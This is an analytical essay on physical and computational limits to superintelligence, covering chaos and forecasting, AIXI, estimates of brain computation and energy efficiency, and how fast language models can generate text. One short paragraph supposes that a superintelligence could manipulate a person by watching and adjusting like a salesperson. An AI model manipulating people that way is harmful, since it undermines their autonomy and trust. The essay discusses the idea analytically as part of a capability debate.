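Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every day, and the forecast is useful until the error reaches 1,000 times its starting size. That takes about ten doublings, so the forecast lasts ten days. If a superintelligence measured the whole atmosphere a million times more precisely, to a hundred-millionth of a degree, the forecast would last only 20 days longer, because a factor of a million is about 20 doublings. Another million-fold improvement would add another 20 days. If the error grew in proportion to time instead, the first improvement would extend the forecast from ten days to ten million.

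In the real atmosphere, errors at the scale of a thunderstorm grow much faster than errors at the scale of a continent, so extra precision in the small details extends a forecast by less than the formula implies.

Hurricane forecasts can still improve a good deal before they reach the limit set by chaos. Google DeepMind's hurricane model makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models, AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026). Michael Lowry found in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026) that its five-day track forecasts were up to 30% better than the official ones from the US National Hurricane Center. An extra day means a lot to a city that has to evacuate, but it is a modest gain by the standards of superintelligence, about what halving the starting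 error would add in the invented example. Chaos theory correctly implies that nobody will forecast a hurricane's path a year ahead, but it did not show that existing three-day forecasts had room to improve.

### Controlling what nobody can predict

Heninger (2023) works through a simpler case, an idealised pinball machine with three round bumpers of radius 2 centimetres, placed 5 centimetres apart. Because the bumpers are curved, two balls on slightly different paths bounce off at different angles, and the gap between them grows at least fivefold before the next collision. A player who could aim to within a tenth of a millimetre would lose track of the ball in four bounces. Aiming to within the width of an atom, a million times more precisely, would extend that only to 12 bounces. Quantum mechanics rules out much greater precision, so no intelligence could plan further ahead than that.

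Yet people can become very good at pinball. As Heninger acknowledges, experts catch the ball on a flipper and send it up ramps where its path is predictable, avoiding the bumpers where they can. In the LessWrong discussion of *You can't predict a game of pinball*, a reviewer cites Gwern's claim that professionals can keep a ball in play for days, until fatigue stops them. The calculation about bounces is right, but it doesn't limit how high a player can score.

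Another commenter in that discussion argues that fast control, good prediction and strong intervention can substitute for one another. The hot gas in a fusion reactor is extremely chaotic, and engineers confine it with simple control systems that react very quickly. These systems correct each disturbance while it is still small, so they don't need a long-range forecast. On this view, a machine could control some systems that people can't by thinking and acting much faster, even if it predicted them no better than people do.

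According to AI Impacts, however, controlling a chaotic system requires pushing on it in the same way as the disturbances that chaos amplifies, and doing so faster than the system's Lyapunov time, which is roughly how long an error takes to nearly triple. A reactor has magnets around the gas for this purpose, but nobody has anything similar for a hurricane. The commenter suggests reducing the damage instead, for example by ending subsidies for building on exposed coasts. That would work without forecasting any particular storm, but it would take decades and the cooperation of many people.

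Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos in the brain may also protect people from manipulation, because a superintelligence could not predict exactly how someone would respond. That protection seems limited. A skilled salesperson watches the customer and adjusts, rather than predicting the whole conversation. A machine could use the same feedback, at least while it was in contact with its target.

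*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that many arguments from chaos would, if sound, also show that human planning is useless, which it isn't. To show that machines can't do much better than people, someone would have to show that people have already found most of the useful regularities in the world. Nobody has shown this, and continuing scientific progress is evidence against it.

### Facts that thinking can't supply

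More thought can't replace missing evidence. If two theories fit everything an agent has seen, and neither is simpler or more plausible than the other, the agent needs new evidence to choose between them. If someone picks a four-digit code at random, a superintelligence that knows nothing else has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing it in one try, the same chance a child has.

Intelligence does help an agent choose what to look at. Trying 10,000 possible codes one at a time would take about 5,000 attempts on average. If the agent can ask yes-or-no questions, it needs only 14, because each good question halves the remaining possibilities and 2^14 is 16,384. A brilliant experimenter could likewise learn from a few well-chosen experiments what others learn from thousands. But some experiments would still be necessary, and even well-designed experiments take time.

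It is much harder to say how much anyone could learn from existing data. One commenter in the pinball discussion imagines a superintelligence that reads everything ever written about whether spinach causes some disease. In the commenter's made-up figures, it narrows the probability from between 30% and 70% to between 56% and 68%, and can't narrow it further without new measurements. Another commenter replies that nobody knows where the limit lies in a real case, and gives the example of a coin toss, which may seem like pure chance to a person but which a robot with a high-speed camera could predict while the coin is in the air. The robot would need a better sensor as well as a better mind, so the example partly supports the first commenter's point.

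### The Legg–Hutter score and AIXI

One theory describes how well an agent could do if missing information were its only handicap. It starts from the score that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter devised, which has an exact formula:

score = the sum, over all environments, of 2^-K × V

K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment (a task and the world it is set in), and V is the agent's expected reward there, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program.

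AIXI, the top scorer, treats every computable environment as a hypothesis and gives simpler ones more weight at the start. If it has seen 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, it predicts further alternation, because a program that alternates forever is shorter than one that stops alternating after six digits. It still gives the longer programs some weight in case one of them is right. As observations arrive, it updates the weights by the rules of probability and chooses the action with the highest expected long-run reward. It explores only when the information is likely to increase its later reward.

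No computer can run AIXI, because weighing every hypothesis would require knowing what every possible program eventually does, including whether it ever produces another output. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether a program will finish. Programmers can build approximations that improve with more computing power, but Genewein and colleagues note that the resources needed by brute-force versions grow very rapidly with each equal gain in intelligence.

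AIXI makes precise the claim that superintelligence isn't omniscience. Even with unlimited computing power, it starts out ignorant and makes mistakes. It can't predict a fair coin, and a specialised program may beat it at a particular task. It is guaranteed only that no other agent does better on the weighted average across environments.

AIXI is much less useful for judging how far a real machine could surpass people. Humans presumably score far below it, but much of the gap may come from AIXI's infinite computing power. The score is also an average over every computable world, while people and machines only need to succeed in this one. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, especially if many systems work together, but they base this mainly on the practical advantages of digital minds, not on AIXI.

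### Does intelligence level off?

The asymptotic intelligence thesis is that intelligence itself approaches a ceiling, so that beyond some point extra resources add almost nothing. This must eventually be true on the Legg–Hutter scale, because the gains of any agent that keeps improving must shrink as it nears the scale's maximum.

Diminishing returns don't imply a ceiling on intelligence. Naam supposes that designing a mind gets harder with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as its makers could then design one only √2 (about 1.41) times as intelligent as they are, or about 70% of its own level. Gwern objects that the AI could copy itself and lose nothing. More importantly, the calculation holds the amount of computing fixed. Under the same square law, four times the computing gives twice the intelligence at every level, so each doubling takes more computing than the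 last but remains possible.

Small improvements in a score that has levelled off can also make a large practical difference. Suppose one agent gets 99% of its steps right and another gets 99.9%, a difference that barely shows on a graph of accuracy. On a task of 1,000 steps that allows no mistakes, the first agent succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts and the second more than once in three. However, an agent that already gets 99.9999% of its steps right gains almost nothing on that task from further improvement.

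How much more intelligence can improve performance depends on the task. Heninger and Johnson give the example of noughts and crosses, which people already play almost perfectly, so a superintelligence could do no better than draw against a careful child. Chaos sets a low ceiling on how accurately anyone can predict the weather a month ahead. Nobody has derived a ceiling from theory for drug design or military planning, and the best human performance is not evidence of one.

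## Brains compared with machines and with each other

The human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms, runs on about 20 watts and performs every mental task that people can do. If we knew how much computing that takes, we could say what hardware a machine would need to match it. If we also knew how close the brain comes to the best that any hardware could do, we could judge how far machines could surpass it. Neuroscience gives only rough answers, and people working from much the same data have reached very different conclusions.

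### Estimating the brain's computing power

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any mental task a brain can do. The method he trusts most counts signals between nerve cells. A neuron sends a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, down a fibre called an axon. The axon branches and meets other neurons at junctions called synapses, where the spike makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire. The main part of the calculation is

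FLOP/s = number of synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike at each synapse

The brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, and Carlsmith thinks an average neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second. If a computer needs one FLOP to work out what a spike does at a synapse, the low figures give 10^13 FLOP/s. If it needs 100 FLOP, the high figures give 10^17 FLOP/s.

Better counting would narrow the first two numbers, but the third depends on which details of a neuron matter to thought, which nobody knows. Carlsmith assumes that learning fits within the same range and that the brain's slower chemical signals add little. One very detailed model of a single neuron, scaled up to the whole brain, would imply about 10^21 FLOP/s. But neurons are noisy and often duplicate one another's work, so a program might reproduce what a group of them does without modelling each one.

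The other methods spread even more widely.

| Method | Estimate for the whole brain (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|
| Counting spikes at synapses | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Scaling up from the retina, with Hans Moravec's simple model of it | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Scaling up from the retina, with recent neural-network models of it | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Scaling up from programs that recognise images | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
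| Comparing the brain's internal communication with a supercomputer's | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

The two retina estimates differ by a factor of at least 10,000. Moravec assumed that the retina only detects edges and motion, but it does much more. The neural networks, on the other hand, may use far more arithmetic than the job needs. The image-recognition estimate starts from a program that needs about 10^9 FLOP per picture. It also depends on what fraction of the brain does the same job, and Carlsmith calls his own guesses at that fraction "very made-up".

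Carlsmith thinks that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed. He compares these estimates of sufficient computing power to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows a builder how many bricks are enough but not the fewest that would work.

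Counting parts can also overstate how much a machine computes. An NVIDIA H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, has 80 billion transistors and a clock that ticks 1.83 billion times a second. If a tenth of the transistors switch at each tick, counting every switch as an operation would overestimate the chip's FLOP/s about 15,000-fold. Counting spikes may overestimate the brain's computation in the same way.

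### One brain against one chip

NVIDIA specifies 40,000 of its newer Rubin chips for a 100-megawatt data centre, with a total of 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. Each chip therefore performs 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s and accounts for 2,500 watts, as much power as 125 brains use.

| Assumed computing power of a brain | Brains that one Rubin chip equals | Brain's FLOP per joule |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | 400 | 5 × 10^11 |
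| 10^15 FLOP/s | 4 | 5 × 10^13 |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 0.04 | 5 × 10^15 |

The data centre performs 1.6 × 10^12 FLOP per joule, so the brain is about 30 times more efficient on the middle estimate. In 4-bit arithmetic, which is less precise but perhaps closer to what synapses do, the data centre reaches 2 × 10^13 operations per joule, and the brain is only 2.5 times more efficient. The uncertainty about the brain is much larger than either difference.

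*More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) estimates a brain's memory at 59 to 590 terabytes by multiplying the number of synapses by about 4.7 bits each. A Rubin chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*, so storing one brain would take between 200 and 2,000 chips. The whole data centre has enough arithmetic for 160,000 brains at 10^15 FLOP/s each, but its 12 petabytes of chip memory would hold only 20 to 200 different brains. Copies of the same mind could share one set of stored parameters, so this hardware is much better suited to running many copies of one mind than many different minds.

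Olin-Ammentorp also compares the energy that people and language models use per word. A person speaks about 200 words a minute on 20 watts, or 6 joules per word. Twelve language models on NVIDIA chips used clearly less. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives a mid-range figure of 1.8 joules per token, or 3.6 joules per word at Olin-Ammentorp's two tokens per word. The models use less only because each chip processes many texts at once. A brain is efficient with a single train of thought, even while it keeps a body alive and monitors its surroundings.

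The brain compares best with machines in the energy it uses to learn. Olin-Ammentorp calculates that 25 years of human life, at 100 watts for the whole body, take about as much energy as training a model with 10 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards. By Sharma's estimate, a frontier training run uses nearly 4,000 times as much, though the company can then copy the trained model.

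The result of an energy comparison between brains and machines changes fivefold depending on whether it counts 20 watts for the brain or 100 for the whole body. Takahashi and Hayashi argue that such comparisons are meaningful only if they state their boundaries and conventions. The figures make it hard to argue that machines lack the raw arithmetic to match a brain, but they don't show that anyone has the software to do it.

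### Cannell's case that the brain is near the limit

In *Brain Efficiency* (2022), an essay on the forum LessWrong, Jacob Cannell argues that the brain is already close to the practical limits of energy efficiency. If he is right, hardware that matches the brain's efficiency will have little room left to improve, and progress afterwards should be slower. If hardware could instead become a million times more efficient than the brain, AI that helped design chips might achieve that improvement quickly.

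The central step concerns wiring, which fills most of the volume of both brains and chips. Cannell treats a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long and assumes that a bit must spend a minimum amount of energy in every tile it crosses. For a reliable signal he puts the minimum at roughly 10^-19 joules, some tens of times the Landauer limit for erasing a bit. The brain has about 10^18 nanometres of wiring, or a million kilometres, and an average stretch of it carries about 10 bits a second:

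wiring power = 10 × 10^18 × 10^-19 = 1 watt

Cannell adds between 0.1 and 1 watt for the synapses. Each synapse performs something like an analogue multiplication, and 8-bit precision requires about 100,000 charged particles to overcome the noise. He puts the brain's actual consumption at 10 watts, which would be within about a factor of ten of the minimum. The same rule predicts that wires on a chip lose about 10^-13 joules per bit per millimetre. Real wires lose close to that amount, which Cannell takes as support for the rule.

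### The wires and the watts

Critics first objected to the tiles, because moving a bit, unlike erasing one, has no minimum energy requirement. DaemonicSigil (2023), in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, gives the example of a hard drive drifting through space, which carries its data any distance without using energy.

In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023), the physicist Steven Byrnes explains where the energy losses in a chip's wires come from. When the voltage at one end of a short wire rises, it rises along the whole wire at practically the same time, so no tile copies a bit to the next. The energy goes into charging the wire, and it grows with the square of the voltage. Ordinary transistors need about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a wire could carry a readable signal at about 0.7 millivolts. Engineers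 use the higher voltage for both because it is much simpler, so the wires use (500 ÷ 0.7)², or about 500,000, times as much energy as they need. Byrnes thinks Cannell's rule is close to the real figure only by coincidence.

The remedy would be a tiny voltage converter at every transistor, or a new kind of switch that works at low voltage. Researchers have demonstrated some of these in the lab, but Byrnes doesn't expect them in commercial chips soon.

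Cannell replied that he had meant only conventional computers, which dissipate the energy of each signal, and accepted that he should say so every time. Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, was also unconvinced by critics who resorted to exotic reversible machines. The critics seem right about the physics. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020*, Riedel also thinks the brain's computation is very unlikely to be anywhere near Landauer's limit. Cannell's remaining argument is an engineering forecast that may well hold for a decade or two, but no law of nature guarantees it.

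Another reply is that even if he is right about the brain's efficiency, it may not matter. One commenter on his essay points out that birds fly further per calorie than aeroplanes, but jet fuel is cheap and aeroplanes are faster. The brain evolved when food was scarce, whereas a company that wants more thought can buy more electricity, which is a small part of the total cost. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, calculate that running a $30,000 H100 at full power for five years costs an American industrial customer about $3,000.

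Cannell largely agrees. He estimates that an early human-level AI would need about a kilowatt, costing roughly $2,000 a year with cooling, and he doesn't think energy would hold back the first such systems. He is more concerned about the total, because a billion of them would need a terawatt, about 5% of all the power humanity uses. So far supply has kept growing. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the power capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, while chips have become only about 40% more efficient each year.

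Another commenter expects AI to improve quickly without waiting for better hardware, through better code, longer training and more chips, all of which are quicker than designing a new chip. Cannell believes that the brain's software is efficient too, but he calls that argument "softer and less quantitative". His best evidence is that people recognise a scene in a tenth of a second to a second, which is only 10 to 100 steps because each step in the brain takes about 10 milliseconds. That leaves little room to make vision more efficient, but it is little evidence about mathematics or planning, and Cannell accepts that the brain is probably very inefficient at multiplying large numbers.

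### How far conventional chips can improve

Ho and colleagues tried to calculate where conventional chips will stop. They add up the two main ways a chip loses energy:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

The estimate assumes that a 4-bit operation takes between 30 and 3,000 switches, each of which uses 10 to 350 times the Landauer limit because it has to be reliable. The wires are assumed to be 12.5 to 190 nanometres long and to operate at 0.1 to 0.6 volts. Repeatedly drawing random values from these ranges gives a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule. Multiplying 16-bit numbers takes about 16 times the energy, so the equivalent is 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of the H100. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, so anything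 from 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency is plausible.

If chips improve by 40% a year, they would achieve a 200-fold improvement in about 16 years. Rubin achieves little of this improvement, since the 4-bit figure for NVIDIA's data centre is still more than 200 times below the ceiling, although it includes power for the whole site and not just the chips.

*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is much more pessimistic, claiming that conventional chips are already close to a minimum of about 100 femtojoules (10^-13 joules) per operation. It cites Ho and colleagues for this, but their central estimate of the minimum works out at 0.2 femtojoules for a 4-bit operation and 3.4 for a 16-bit one. NVIDIA's data centre already uses 50 femtojoules for a 4-bit operation.

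The efficiency ceiling that Ho and colleagues calculate is about 90 times the brain's efficiency if a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s, and about equal to it if a brain does 10^17. Cannell's conclusion therefore depends heavily on the brain's FLOP/s, which nobody knows to within a factor of a hundred. Ho and colleagues' model also leaves out reversible circuits, chips that compute inside their memory, and wires at the very low voltages that Byrnes describes, any of which could raise the ceiling.

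### Why brains can't simply grow or speed up

Over hundreds of millions of years of evolution, several obstacles have limited the size and speed of brains. The first is the amount of food they require. The human brain makes up 2% of the body's weight but uses 20% of its resting energy, or 65% in a newborn, according to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*.

By Cannell's figures, the brain gives off about 1,000 watts of heat per square metre of its surface, similar to bright sunlight, and would overheat without blood flow. A brain of the same design that ran a thousand times faster would give off about 10 kilowatts. The brain has only blood and sweat to cool it, whereas engineers can pipe heat from a small chip to a large radiator.

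In most mammals, larger brains have larger neurons that sit further apart, so signals have further to travel. Thicker axons carry signals faster, but doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and speeds up its signals by only about 40%. Wiring also takes up a larger share of larger brains, which helps explain why a cow is no cleverer than a mouse despite having a brain more than 100 times larger. Primates partly avoid these problems because their neurons stay small even in species with larger brains. By Scientific American's figures, a rodent with as many neurons as a person would need a 45-kilogram brain.

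Making the brain's parts smaller would shorten the distances between them, but thin axons are noisy. A neuron fires when ion channels, tiny valves in its membrane, let charged atoms through, and heat sometimes opens a channel at random. A thick axon has so many channels that one stray opening doesn't matter. Simon Laughlin of the University of Cambridge and his collaborators calculated that at a width of 150 to 200 nanometres, a single stray opening can set off a false signal. The brain's thinnest axons probably misfire about six times a second, and slightly thinner ones would misfire more than 100 times a second.

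Birth may set another limit, because a baby's head has to fit through the pelvis of a mother who walks upright. Anthropologists have long discussed this, though humans might have evolved a way around it if larger brains had otherwise been an advantage. Laughlin expects diminishing returns from bigger brains but no hard ceiling.

The limits on light speed and cooling mean that data centres also have wiring and heat problems, but these begin at a very different scale than in brains. Builders can add a second hall or a new power line and discard a bad design, whereas a brain can evolve only through changes that keep the animal alive and use the cells it already has.

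### Humans and chimpanzees

A human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's and has much the same kinds of cells. Given that similarity, Yudkowsky treats the gap between chimpanzees fishing for termites with sticks and people walking on the Moon as evidence that modest improvements to a brain can bring enormous gains in ability. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he argues that human evolution did not need ever longer periods or vastly larger brains, as it should have if each step up in intelligence were much harder than the last.

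A commenter on Cannell's essay argues that if civilisation appears as soon as some species is clever enough to accumulate technology, the first species to manage it will probably be only just clever enough. Humans would then be near the bottom of the range of minds that can build a civilisation. Cannell replies, correctly, that we can't infer from this where the top of the range is, but it does give us less reason to presume that the top is close to us.

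The anthropologist Joseph Henrich explains the gap differently in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). He describes an experiment in which two-year-old children did about as well as chimpanzees on problems of space, quantity and cause, and far better only at learning from others. He argues that people are powerful mainly because each generation inherits what earlier ones worked out. He tells of intelligent European explorers who starved in places where local people lived comfortably, because the explorers did not know how to find and prepare food there.

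The long history of our species fits this account. People with brains about as large as ours lived for well over 100,000 years with stone tools, so the threefold difference in size can't by itself explain the Moon landing. *If Anyone Builds It* adds the example of human groups that dominated others with similar brains. The book uses this example to show how far a small advantage can go, but the example supports Henrich at least as well, since those groups differed from the others mostly in what their ancestors had passed down to them.

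Culture can't be the whole explanation either. In the 1930s the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised a young chimpanzee called Gua alongside their baby son, but she never learned to speak. Something in the human brain lets people absorb a culture. Cannell thinks the decisive change was language, which let ideas outlive the people who had them, and that a species crosses this threshold only once.

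If so, AI will not get the same jump, because language models start with much of what humanity has written down. They could still add to that knowledge much faster than people do, since copies of a model can pool what they learn.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, draws a different lesson in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argues that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not for skill at science or technology, so a small change in selection pressures could have produced animals much better at making things. Once our ancestors could pass on skills, evolution began to favor learning and inventing, and those abilities improved quickly. AI companies, by contrast, try to make every model as useful as they can. Christiano therefore doesn't expect a sudden leap from a nearly useless AI to an overwhelmingly powerful one, although he thinks progress could still be very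 fast.

His argument is about how smoothly ability rises, so Yudkowsky could accept much of it and still be right about how high ability can go. The evidence is also thin, since it is one comparison between two species, and many things changed in the human lineage at about the same time.

### Differences between people

People differ from one another far less than they differ from chimpanzees, but their achievements vary enormously. The usual example is John von Neumann, who made major contributions to quantum theory, game theory, computing and the design of the atomic bomb. A commenter cites him as proof that a human brain can be orders of magnitude more productive without using noticeably more energy. Cannell disagrees, saying von Neumann shows only that some people learn unusually efficient ways to handle numbers.

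Output is a poor measure of how much people differ in ability. A mathematician who proves a theorem a month before a rival gets nearly all the credit, and early success brings better students and more time to think. A hundredfold gap in achievement may therefore come from a much smaller gap in ability. Von Neumann's achievements are weak evidence that a mind can be a hundred times better than average, but they suggest that a small mental advantage can make a large difference in competitive work.

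Some of the variation in intelligence between people seems to lie in how their brains are connected. Scientific American describes a 2009 study by Martijn van den Heuvel, who found that people with shorter paths between brain areas tended to have higher IQs. Edward Bullmore and his collaborators tested 29 healthy people and found that those whose brain areas communicated most directly and quickly had the best working memory. These are correlations, the second from a very small group, and they don't show that rewiring a person's brain would make them more intelligent. If the connection is causal, though, outstanding minds differ from ordinary ones partly in how their parts are arranged, which counting synapses or FLOP/s doesn't measure.

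## How fast an AI can think

Even a busy neuron fires only about 200 times a second, while the transistors in a computer chip switch billions of times a second. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom puts the gap at a factor of about ten million, which suggests that a digital mind could think millions of times faster than a human one.

If Anyone Builds It makes a more cautious version of this argument. It gives neurons 100 firings a second and supposes that a machine needs 1,000 transistor operations, one after another, to do the work of one spike. For a chip that switches a billion times a second, the speed-up is

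1,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000 ÷ 100 = 10,000

The 1,000 refers to sequential steps, not the amount of hardware. A circuit that multiplies two numbers contains thousands of transistors, but most of them work at the same time, so the circuit produces the answer within a few clock cycles. A machine could need an enormous number of transistors to imitate one neuron and still run faster than the neuron.

The argument is about a machine in which every neuron has its own circuits. Almost no AI system works like that today. A typical chip has far fewer arithmetic units than the model has parameters, so it must keep fetching parameters from memory and reusing the same units.

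### Erdil's objection and the replies

In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2023), Erdil objects that almost nothing useful happens in one tick of a chip's clock. A tick on NVIDIA's A100 chip lasts a little under a nanosecond. Reading from the nearest memory takes about 30 ticks, and reading from the next nearest takes 200 to 350. A neural network's basic operation is matrix multiplication, which combines a table of parameters with a set of inputs. Even a tiny multiplication takes at least 4.5 microseconds, and one that makes good use of the chip takes about 100 microseconds.

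A typical language model has about 100 layers, with at least two matrix multiplications in each, and every one needs the result of the one before:

time per token = 200 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds

At 20 milliseconds per token, the chip produces 50 tokens per second, not far above human reading speed. It can work on many texts at once, but this raises total throughput, not the speed of each text. Erdil adds that a brain, at 10^15 FLOP/s, does enough arithmetic to run such a model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. He concludes that the models of 2023 did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense.

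Erdil is right that clock speed is a poor measure of thinking speed, but 50 tokens per second is not a physical limit. His figure assumes that each multiplication takes 100 microseconds, which is long enough to keep an expensive chip busy. At the minimum of 4.5 microseconds, the same calculation gives about 1,100 tokens per second, though a real model would need many chips to get near that. His conclusion also depends on what one counts. A model that performs 200 multiplications in sequence every 20 milliseconds takes 10,000 steps per second, while the brain, at about 10 milliseconds per step, takes about 100. By this measure the model is already 100 times faster at 50 tokens per second, but nobody knows how many steps of one kind are equivalent to a step of the other.

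One commenter, an engineer who works on AI chips, replied that the hardware could have a separate multiplier for every connection in the network. An H100 has about 560,000 multipliers, so a model with 175 billion parameters would need about 310,000 times as much silicon, or roughly 300 square metres. The commenter estimated that such a machine could run one to two million times faster than a brain.

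Erdil answered that a single chip with 10^15 multipliers, about one for each synapse in a brain, would cover two square kilometres, and the speed of light would limit its clock to about 300,000 ticks a second. The commenter proposed thousands of smaller chips with their own clocks, joined by optical links, but Erdil thought the delay per token would be much the same. The commenter conceded nobody was likely to build the machine, because slower systems that share their hardware among many users earn far more from the same silicon.

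Another commenter argued that whenever AI has managed a task, it has done it far faster than people. Erdil replied that "far faster" can describe speed advantages of very different sizes. A language model at 50 tokens per second writes about 20 times as fast as a person who types a word a second, whereas computers multiply large numbers at least ten billion times faster than people do. He also gave a counterexample from 1997, when an ordinary computer needed far more time to think than the best human chess players to play as well as they did.

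### Memory, synchronisation and layers

For every token, a chip has to fetch the parameters again and also read a cache of intermediate results from the text so far. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) calculates that for GPT-3, a model from 2020 with 350 gigabytes of parameters, the cache for a text of 128,000 tokens would take up 618 gigabytes. Newer designs make the cache much smaller, but a model still writes more slowly as its text gets longer.

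A model can read much faster than it writes, because it can process all the tokens of an existing text at once. According to figures in *Human-less LLM Serving* (Lian, Chen and colleagues, 2026), one A100 GPU running a model with 7 billion parameters can write at most about 145 tokens per second for a single user, but has enough computing power to read more than 10,000 per second. An AI's speed advantage over people is therefore larger when it reads than when it reasons.

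Splitting a model across many chips speeds up text generation, but the chips must repeatedly exchange partial results. Erdil reports that on a standard eight-chip NVIDIA machine, each exchange takes at least 30 microseconds, even for a single byte. A model with more layers needs more exchanges per token, and adding chips doesn't reduce that number.

Without this delay, an operator could quadruple a model's speed for every doubling of the cost per token. Erdil finds that the delay makes speed rise only with about the cube root of memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips read from memory, so doubling the speed takes about eight times the bandwidth.

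### A large model on 128 chips

Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, a study from NVIDIA Research, work out how fast language models could run if engineers removed every avoidable delay. Their formula is

time per token = the larger of (arithmetic time) and (memory time) + synchronisation time

One of their examples is Llama 3 405B, an open model from Meta with 405 billion parameters and 126 layers. With one byte per parameter and a text of 4,000 tokens, the chips have to read 378 gigabytes for each token. There are 128 chips, each of which reads 4 terabytes per second:

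memory time = 378 ÷ (128 × 4,000) seconds = 0.738 milliseconds

The chips exchange results three times per layer, and the study allows 1.5 microseconds for each exchange:

synchronisation time = 126 × 3 × 1.5 microseconds = 0.567 milliseconds

The arithmetic takes about 0.003 milliseconds and happens while the chips are reading, so it adds no time. The total is 1.305 milliseconds per token, or 766 tokens per second. Davies and colleagues give 776, but the difference disappears if a terabyte is 1,024 gigabytes instead of 1,000.

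| Number of chips | Tokens per second for one user |
|---|---|
| 8 | 86 |
| 32 | 290 |
| 128 | 776 |

Using sixteen times as many chips makes the model only nine times faster. Better memory would help, but even with infinitely fast memory, the 0.567 milliseconds of synchronisation would limit the model to about 1,760 tokens per second. Exceeding that limit would also require faster synchronisation. Davies and colleagues calculate that technologies now in development, such as stacked memory and chips the size of a whole silicon wafer, could reach 1,500 to 2,800 tokens per second on texts of 128,000 tokens.

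At 10,000 tokens per second, a model has 0.1 milliseconds for each token. All 378 exchanges would have to fit into that time, leaving at most 0.26 microseconds for each, even if reading from memory took no time. Davies and colleagues conclude that reaching 10,000 tokens per second will require smaller models, shorter contexts, or new algorithms that do more of the work in parallel.

These figures overestimate how fast today's hardware runs. When Davies and colleagues timed one matrix multiplication on an H100, it took 736 microseconds, five times as long as their formula predicted. In a detailed simulation of a commercial chip, the three models they studied ran at between 44% and 64% of the predicted speed. Much of the H100's delay came from software, which engineers can improve.

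Speculative decoding is one algorithm that already speeds up large models. A small, fast model guesses the next several tokens, and the large model checks the guesses in a single forward pass, keeping those that match what it would have written. Erdil estimates that this can double the speed of a large model at no extra cost.

Pankratov and Alistarh (2025) prove in *Speculative Decoding Speed-of-Light* that the gain from speculative decoding grows only with the logarithm of the number of guesses the large model can check at once. Going from 100 guesses to 1,000 adds no more tokens per pass than going from 10 to 100. The proof assumes that each token's predictability is independent of the previous token's. Pankratov and Alistarh call this assumption unreasonable, but their tests on Llama models fit the result well. The theorem covers methods that must reproduce the large model's output exactly,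 so it does not rule out a new kind of model that writes many tokens at once.

### The fastest chips in 2026

The start-up Taalas has built something close to the dedicated hardware that Erdil's critic described. Its HC1 chip has a single language model, Llama 3.1 8B, built into its circuits, so it doesn't need to fetch parameters from separate memory. Bajic says in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that the chip generates 17,000 tokens per second for one user. A tester for heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* got almost 16,000 from the public demonstration. On the same model, an NVIDIA H200 generates about 230 and Cerebras's wafer-sized chip about 1,900.

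The chip that reaches this speed can run only Llama 3.1 8B, which was a small model even when Meta released it in 2024. heise online notes that a compressed version will run, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi. To fit the model onto the chip, Taalas stored its parameters with only 3 or 6 bits each, and Bajic acknowledges that this makes the answers somewhat worse. Customers can make small adjustments, but a different model requires a new chip, which AnySilicon says involves changing two layers of the design and about two months of manufacturing. AnySilicon also points out that the speed test used short texts of 1,000 tokens.

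Taalas planned to put a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, on its next chip by this winter, and AMD (2026) agreed in August to buy the company. The small model's speed gives a rough estimate of how fast a large model might run on such hardware. At 17,000 tokens per second, each of the small model's 32 layers takes about 1.8 microseconds. If each of the 126 layers in Llama 3 405B took as long, that model, spread over some 50 chips, would write about 4,300 tokens per second. The real figure would probably be lower, because this assumes that a much larger layer takes no longer than a small one.

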